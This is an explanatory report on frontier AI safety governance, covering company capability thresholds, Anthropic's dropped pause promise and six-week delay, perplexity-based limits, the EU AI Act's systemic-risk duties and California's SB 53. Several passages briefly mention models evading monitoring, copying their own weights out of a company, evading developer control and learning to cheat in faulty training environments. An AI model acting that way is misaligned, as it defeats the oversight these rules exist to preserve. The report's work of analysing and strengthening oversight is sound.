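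OpenAI's "High" level covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" covers abilities that open new routes. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels mark the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its list in September 2025, and in April 2026 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

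Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, which is surprising given how much its models have improved at hacking. The company can still restrict a model because of its hacking ability, but the policy doesn't set a level at which it must.

The hazard closest to superintelligence is automated AI research, and Anthropic's threshold for it is high. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling here means achieving two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and also make their methods three times as efficient. Together, these improvements multiply effective computing power by

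3 × 3 = 9.

At double the rate, one year would bring

9 × 9 = 81.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI. A company could therefore depend on AI for much of its progress and remain below the threshold, as long as the models couldn't replace its whole research staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

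The policy does cover some internal use. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the report must include any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If, between reports, the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can keep using the model during that time.

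#### Who checks the company's judgment

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

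Outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important safety information. The trust can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they have 30 days to comment on a report that the chief executive has already approved, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

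Anthropic has since gone further than its policy requires. In *Measurements*, it announced a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the first evaluators had started. This is a more useful check than a review at the end because people who work inside a company can notice problems before a report is written.

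The analysis of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework calls the update an improvement overall. However, it describes the new governance section as thin and criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies records which provisions each policy contains, but not how good they are. All twelve companies explain how they will update their policies. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and the exceptions are Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Naver. The comparison also doesn't distinguish an unconditional promise to halt from one that lapses if competitors continue.

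### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework contained an unusually strong promise. According to GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without sufficient protection. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which has no such unilateral commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

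Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped and less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research protect the weights even against well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

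The remaining promise depends on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither duty applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. This is probably the most likely situation, since Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

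OpenAI's 2025 framework already included a similar exception, under which the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For instance, someone might have taken a job there because the company had promised to stop. A defender of the change, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. The defender conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

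Both are partly right. The warning was in the policy, but a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business, and competition is the most predictable reason it would. Every other company can also make Anthropic's argument about competitors. If they all accept it, they all keep going, including those that would prefer to stop. A rule that applied to all of them would remove this problem, and Anthropic now favours having third parties judge every frontier developer's safety case.

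### Holding back models that can hack

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability too dangerous for a general release, although the model was not a superintelligence. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had a tool of similar strength.

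Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Finding a flaw means noticing, say, that a program fails to check the length of a password. Exploiting it means writing an attack that uses the mistake to take over the machine. Defenders mostly need help finding flaws, since they can often repair one without building a complete attack. The clearest improvement was in the skill attackers need most, so Epoch's assessment supports the restriction fairly well.

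The restriction on this class of model lasted two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders a head start, but only at the organisations Anthropic had chosen.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August, this time with a threshold in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, then an upcoming model, and announced this the next day. The company treated uncertainty as a reason to act and told the public before release, which is how a framework should work at the disclosure stage. Models under the Astra name have since gone on sale, so the finding didn't keep them off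 the market for long.

A company can also stop training for reasons its framework didn't anticipate, such as a real incident rather than a test score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait

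On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had voluntarily postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons, which were to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary and that Anthropic had also paused model launches.

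After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants legislation to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with its model that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it suspects the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its staff can improve their methods on existing models, then use those improvements in the delayed training run.

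The 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving AI. Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

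A 14-day wait can cause a delay of more than 14 days because it applies again to each new model. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, who thinks the offer hopelessly inadequate, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six full waits would add up to

6 × 14 = 84 days.

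The real delay would be shorter because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers would keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

These estimates depend on a model of something that has never happened, so the exact number of days means little. But they are far below the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain, and only a very large error would close the gap. The six-week delay is easier to defend because its main purpose was to secure the weights and improve alignment. Six weeks of work on either could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow the company more than the delay.

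### Limits based on perplexity

Anthropic's measures bind only Anthropic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a measurement that several companies could use to set common limits. Each company would commit not to train past a given level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone.

The measurement is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the *loss* is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the whole text, and

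perplexity = 2^loss.

Suppose a model gives four successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 2. Their average, the loss, is 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 1 and a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually use natural logarithms for the loss, which changes its unit but not the perplexity.

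Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that later techniques mainly harness that intelligence. If so, perplexity measures progress more directly than training compute does, because it also reflects better pretraining methods. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the comparison, even though they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

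Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in return. But he had three objections to using perplexity as a limit. The first is that it ignores *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives his examples, scored on a combined measure of capability:

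| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point by comparing GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly equal losses despite a gap of 22 points.

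Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. A company could easily stay within the limit by changing its training so that the model's loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model can learn bad habits in an environment that accidentally rewards cheating.

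In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a cap led them to concentrate on other methods. A slowdown of that size would be much larger than any estimated for Anthropic's 14-day wait.

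Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measurement among several. He also wants companies to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions would answer his first objection, but tests of evasion and research ability are harder to standardise than predictions of text. The companies would also need a way to verify one another's results, because both sets of published figures come from internal measurements. A competitor deciding whether to hold back a model would want an outsider to run the same tests on the same texts.

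## The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have legal duties in addition to their own frameworks. The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

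These rules do not prohibit superintelligence. If a company built a superintelligence and sold it in Europe, the law would classify it as a model with systemic risk, and the company would have the same duties as the developer of a much weaker model in that category.

### How a model enters the class

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. It regards a model as general-purpose if the developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. Article 53 requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, among other basic duties.

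The extra duties begin when a model has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will.

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady speed for 90 days. It passes the threshold after

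90 × (10^25) / (6 × 10^25) = 15 days.

The company can't wait until day 29 to notify the Commission. Its two weeks start when it plans the run, because it knows the run's size then, so the Commission should hear about most large models before training begins or soon afterwards. An authority enforcing a ban on superintelligence would want the same information at about the same time.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a company might show that its training method was inefficient and that its model is far behind the most capable ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

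The Commission can also designate a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission's 2024 guidance gives several reasons why a model below the threshold might still pose systemic risks, including how many people it reaches and its *scaffolding*, the software and tools around it. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

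The class still contains only general-purpose models, so the Commission couldn't use these articles to designate a small model that only designs proteins, however dangerous it was.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 gives four duties to developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

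The Act leaves most of the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Only the Code's Safety and Security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

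Developers must meet these duties whether or not they follow the Code, which is voluntary. A developer that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means" under Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance with the law either.

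Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the Code (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta is the most prominent company that refused to sign. Its models are subject to the same law, but the Commission has said that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

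### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess. One is that a model could make it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. *Cyber offence* covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, and *harmful manipulation* covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI models as possible causes, so this risk is closest to the concerns behind a ban.

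Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to economic security and concentration of power, which most safety frameworks ignore. But a company has to act on such a risk only if it concludes that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. A company that sells AI to employers has little reason to conclude this about job losses.

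For each risk, the company describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with *systemic risk tiers*, which resemble the capability thresholds in safety frameworks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current abilities. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four named ones, the company can use other criteria. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but as a signatory Anthropic has to set one for the EU.

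The comparison must include a safety margin. Suppose a company sets a tier at 80% on a virology test and, because its testers may have missed some of the model's ability, adds a margin of ten percentage points. A model that scores 74% would then count as having reached the tier, because

74 + 10 = 84.

These numbers are invented, and the chapter sets none. It requires the margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

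If a risk is unacceptable, the company must stop developing, selling and using the model until it has reduced the risk. It might add safeguards, restrict who can use the model or withdraw it, and must then repeat the assessment. This promise is stronger than those in the companies' own frameworks because it contains no exception for a race against less careful competitors. However, each company sets its own tiers and margins, and the Code sets no maximum level of risk. A company with lenient criteria could keep its promise and still release a dangerous model, unless the AI Office challenged those criteria.

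Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. If the estimates were honest, an authority preparing to enforce a ban could use them to decide which companies to watch first.

### The Model Report and outside testing

By the time a model goes on the market, its developer must send the AI Office a *Model Report*. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what could make that judgment wrong. It also contains the test results, with at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples must be chosen at random, which makes it harder for the developer to show only flattering ones.

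The company must describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to do so. The Office can therefore learn something about the company's progress towards automated research, even if the models used for that research are not on sale.

However, the company can release the model on the day it submits the report, without waiting for officials to approve or read it. The AI Office can also accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith. The company would still have to submit an interim report immediately with its reasons for going ahead, but the public could be using the model for three weeks before officials saw the evidence. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, a company would need approval before releasing a model.

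Signatories must update the report if something seriously undermines their case for release, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

The Code also requires outside testing, which most companies' own frameworks leave largely to their discretion. The testers must be financially independent of the company and have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Testers must also match a realistic attacker's skill at *elicitation*. If criminals could make the model better at hacking by connecting it to better tools, a test without those tools would not be good enough.

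A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment or one that was on the market before the Code. The second is when the company searched early and found no qualified testers, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception could apply quite often, since Christoph describes the supply of qualified evaluators as very thin.

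After release, companies must also give independent researchers free access to their most capable models. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and they can usually delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

#### Protecting the weights

Under the security rules, a company must be able to resist attackers such as a group comparable to ten experienced hackers who have no existing access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also be able to resist insiders, including any model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. It has to prepare for state intelligence services, which have far more money, only if it expects them to attack. The leading developers can reasonably expect such attacks.

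### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
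| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model was involved. Barring exceptional circumstances, the deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of that involvement. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's network on 10 February and its developer finds out on 1 March, the first report is due by 6 March. If the developer files it that day and the case remains open, an update is due by 3 April. If the developer resolves the incident on 10 April, the final report is due within 60 days, by 9 June.

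Under this system, a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report incidents, because it learns of them later. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring companies to search police reports, news and social media for incidents, and to give users a way to report them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission considers it essential that companies start keeping records before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, the evidence of what an agent did may no longer exist when someone asks for it.

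It is less clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered. An agent that enters another company's computer for a few minutes and changes nothing has caused a breach, but its developer might not consider it serious. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but the draft covers AI systems in high-risk uses and expressly excludes the Article 55 duty. Whether developers had to report the AI break-ins of 2026 depends partly on what counts as serious.

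Companies don't have to report every *near miss*, an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. They must consider near misses when they assess risks, and include relevant patterns in later incident reports. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but unfortunately the AI Office will often hear about them only after an accident.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

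Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had three main powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with the help of independent experts. According to Christoph, the Commission can get access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

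Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can order measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". This protects companies from orders based on rumours, but it could delay action by weeks when a model is already causing harm. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. European competition authorities often settle cases in a similar way.

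The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal when

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million.

A company with less than €500 million in turnover could therefore pay a fine of up to €15 million, and a company with €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The 3% limit is lower than the 4% under the EU's data protection law and the 6% under its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. A company that expects to earn tens of billions from a model might accept a fine of 3% of its turnover, so the power to take the model off the market is probably the stronger deterrent.

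These powers do not yet cover every model. According to WSGR, an American law firm, companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. The delay matters little for the leading companies' newest products. It is a bigger concern for older open-weight models, which people can keep using long after the developers stop working on them.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

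In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the main rules for *high-risk systems*, which are AI systems in sensitive uses, such as remote face recognition, or in regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules for sensitive uses were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

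This delay did not change the timetable for the systemic-risk rules, because the Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55 or the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The EU also added a prohibition, which applies from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Under one amendment, the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act and can only publish an assessment of whether it is adequate. The stated reason was that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies with the law. The Code will therefore remain a voluntary way for companies to meet their legal duties.

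The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It also made the office responsible for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. When the office investigates these systems, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff and seal records. To investigate the underlying models, the Commission still has to rely on documents and its own evaluations. Most leading developers do their research in the United States, where EU officials could not enter their offices anyway.

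### Dialogues first, with a small staff

The AI Office prefers to settle problems by talking to companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". The Office held these dialogues with developers throughout the year before its enforcement powers took effect, and planned to continue and perhaps intensify them afterwards. It would use those powers only where the dialogues were not enough.

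The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published on 3 August, announced preparations but no investigation of a particular developer. The 60-member Scientific Panel had recently met for the first time. The Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser and had opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if they think the model's developer has broken the rules.

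Dialogues make sense for a new regulator, because engineers may speak more openly if an admission doesn't immediately lead to a fine. A dialogue can also get a problem fixed in days, whereas a formal case could take years. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a private conversation changed anything, and companies may delay if they think the regulator will never go further.

Christoph compares the situation with the Digital Services Act. Within months of the Act's main duties taking effect, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. None of the early cases produced a fine in the first year, but they showed that the Commission would investigate large companies, and some platforms began to take the law more seriously. Christoph suggests that the AI Office could have a similar effect by asking every signatory to show how it is following the Code. This would be an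 easy way to start, since the companies should already have the documents.

The Office's capacity is a bigger problem. Christoph says the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small and has less experience to draw on than the Digital Services Act team had. The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

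A new clause in the Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but it specifies no number of staff and leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. The Omnibus also gave the Office many new systems to supervise. Even a well-written Model Report is of limited use if nobody has time to check its claims. The people best able to check them can usually earn much more at the companies they would be supervising.

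### What the rules leave out

The Act does not apply to AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, according to the text published by ETO AGORA. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a model to the public and a special version to an army still has to follow the rules for the public version. But the Act does not cover a hacking system that an intelligence agency uses only for its own operations, however dangerous the system would be if someone stole it.

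The Act regulates models on the EU market and also excludes those that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. This exclusion fits awkwardly with the notification duty, which can start before training, and with the Code, which has signatories assess risks throughout development. These early duties work reasonably well for a model that a company intends to sell in Europe, because the company will need the evidence they produce at release. If the company never offers the model there, the Commission has a much weaker basis for enforcing anything.

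On internal use, the Commission's 2024 guidance refers to recital 97, a passage in the Act's introduction that helps officials and courts interpret the law. The recital exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so a company that uses such a model only internally can't rely on this exemption.

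An unreleased model that designs experiments for its successor is a harder case. The company could call this ordinary research, which the Act doesn't cover until a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that recital 97 covers every model with systemic risk. But a recital only guides the reading of the Act's articles and can't override them, so the company might win. It could then automate much of its research before the Act applied to the model doing the work. The Commission might learn of that model only from a few lines in the report on a different model. A government that wanted to stop recursive self-improvement before it produced a superintelligence would need a clearer rule.

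The systemic-risk duties also apply to open-weight models, because the Act's partial exemption for free and open-source models excludes those with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms. Under the final Code, a developer must choose safeguards that suit how it plans to distribute the model, and must consider that people may retrain the model to remove them. For a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses, this should be a strong argument against publishing the weights.

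Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has to protect them. The Code also exempts a closed model from its security rules if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. But a model can be worse than an open-weight model at most tasks and still be better at designing pathogens, and the Code doesn't specify how to compare the two. The Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but this would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

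## California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI is much shorter than the EU's and leaves more to the companies. Its official name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but most people call it SB 53, after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the state about certain serious incidents. The state can seek penalties if they don't, but the law gives it no power to stop them from releasing a model. New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions.

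### Who has to comply

The law applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant changes that the developer makes after the first training run. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26,

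so the model is a frontier model. A company can't avoid the law by shifting work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which was one of Kaplan's worries about a limit based on perplexity.

A company becomes a *frontier developer* as soon as it starts to train such a model, if it has itself used that much computing power or intends to. A start-up might download an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, then use 10^22 more to remove its refusals. The result could be more dangerous than the original, but the start-up has used only a tiny fraction of the computing power, so it doesn't appear to be a frontier developer and would have no duties under SB 53.

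A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd measure for this purpose, because a company could raise $10 billion from investors and build a superintelligence without counting as large, as long as it sold nothing before it succeeded.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | All frontier developers |
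| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Respect the rights of protected whistleblowers | All frontier developers |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones only |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | Large ones only |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large ones only |
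| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large ones only |

The law's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would violate SB 53, but the state could fine it only under another law.

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Most of these duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the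 control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out a good deal of serious harm. If an agent steals $20 million from each of 100 companies in unrelated attacks, the total loss is

100 × $20 million = $2 billion,

but no single incident comes near the threshold. If a criminal gang closely directs a model through one enormous attack on a bank, the model isn't acting without human oversight, so the attack probably falls outside the second category whatever it costs. Job losses don't fit the definition at all, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

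The law also excludes risks from information that anyone can find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model of this general kind. A developer can therefore excuse its model's chemistry answers by pointing to a textbook, but not to a competitor's chatbot. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's framework, which allows arguments about marginal risk.

### What large developers must publish and send

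A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. It must review the framework at least once a year.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, whereas before it risked mainly embarrassment. But the company can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In February 2026, after the law had taken effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from weakening its framework in this way.

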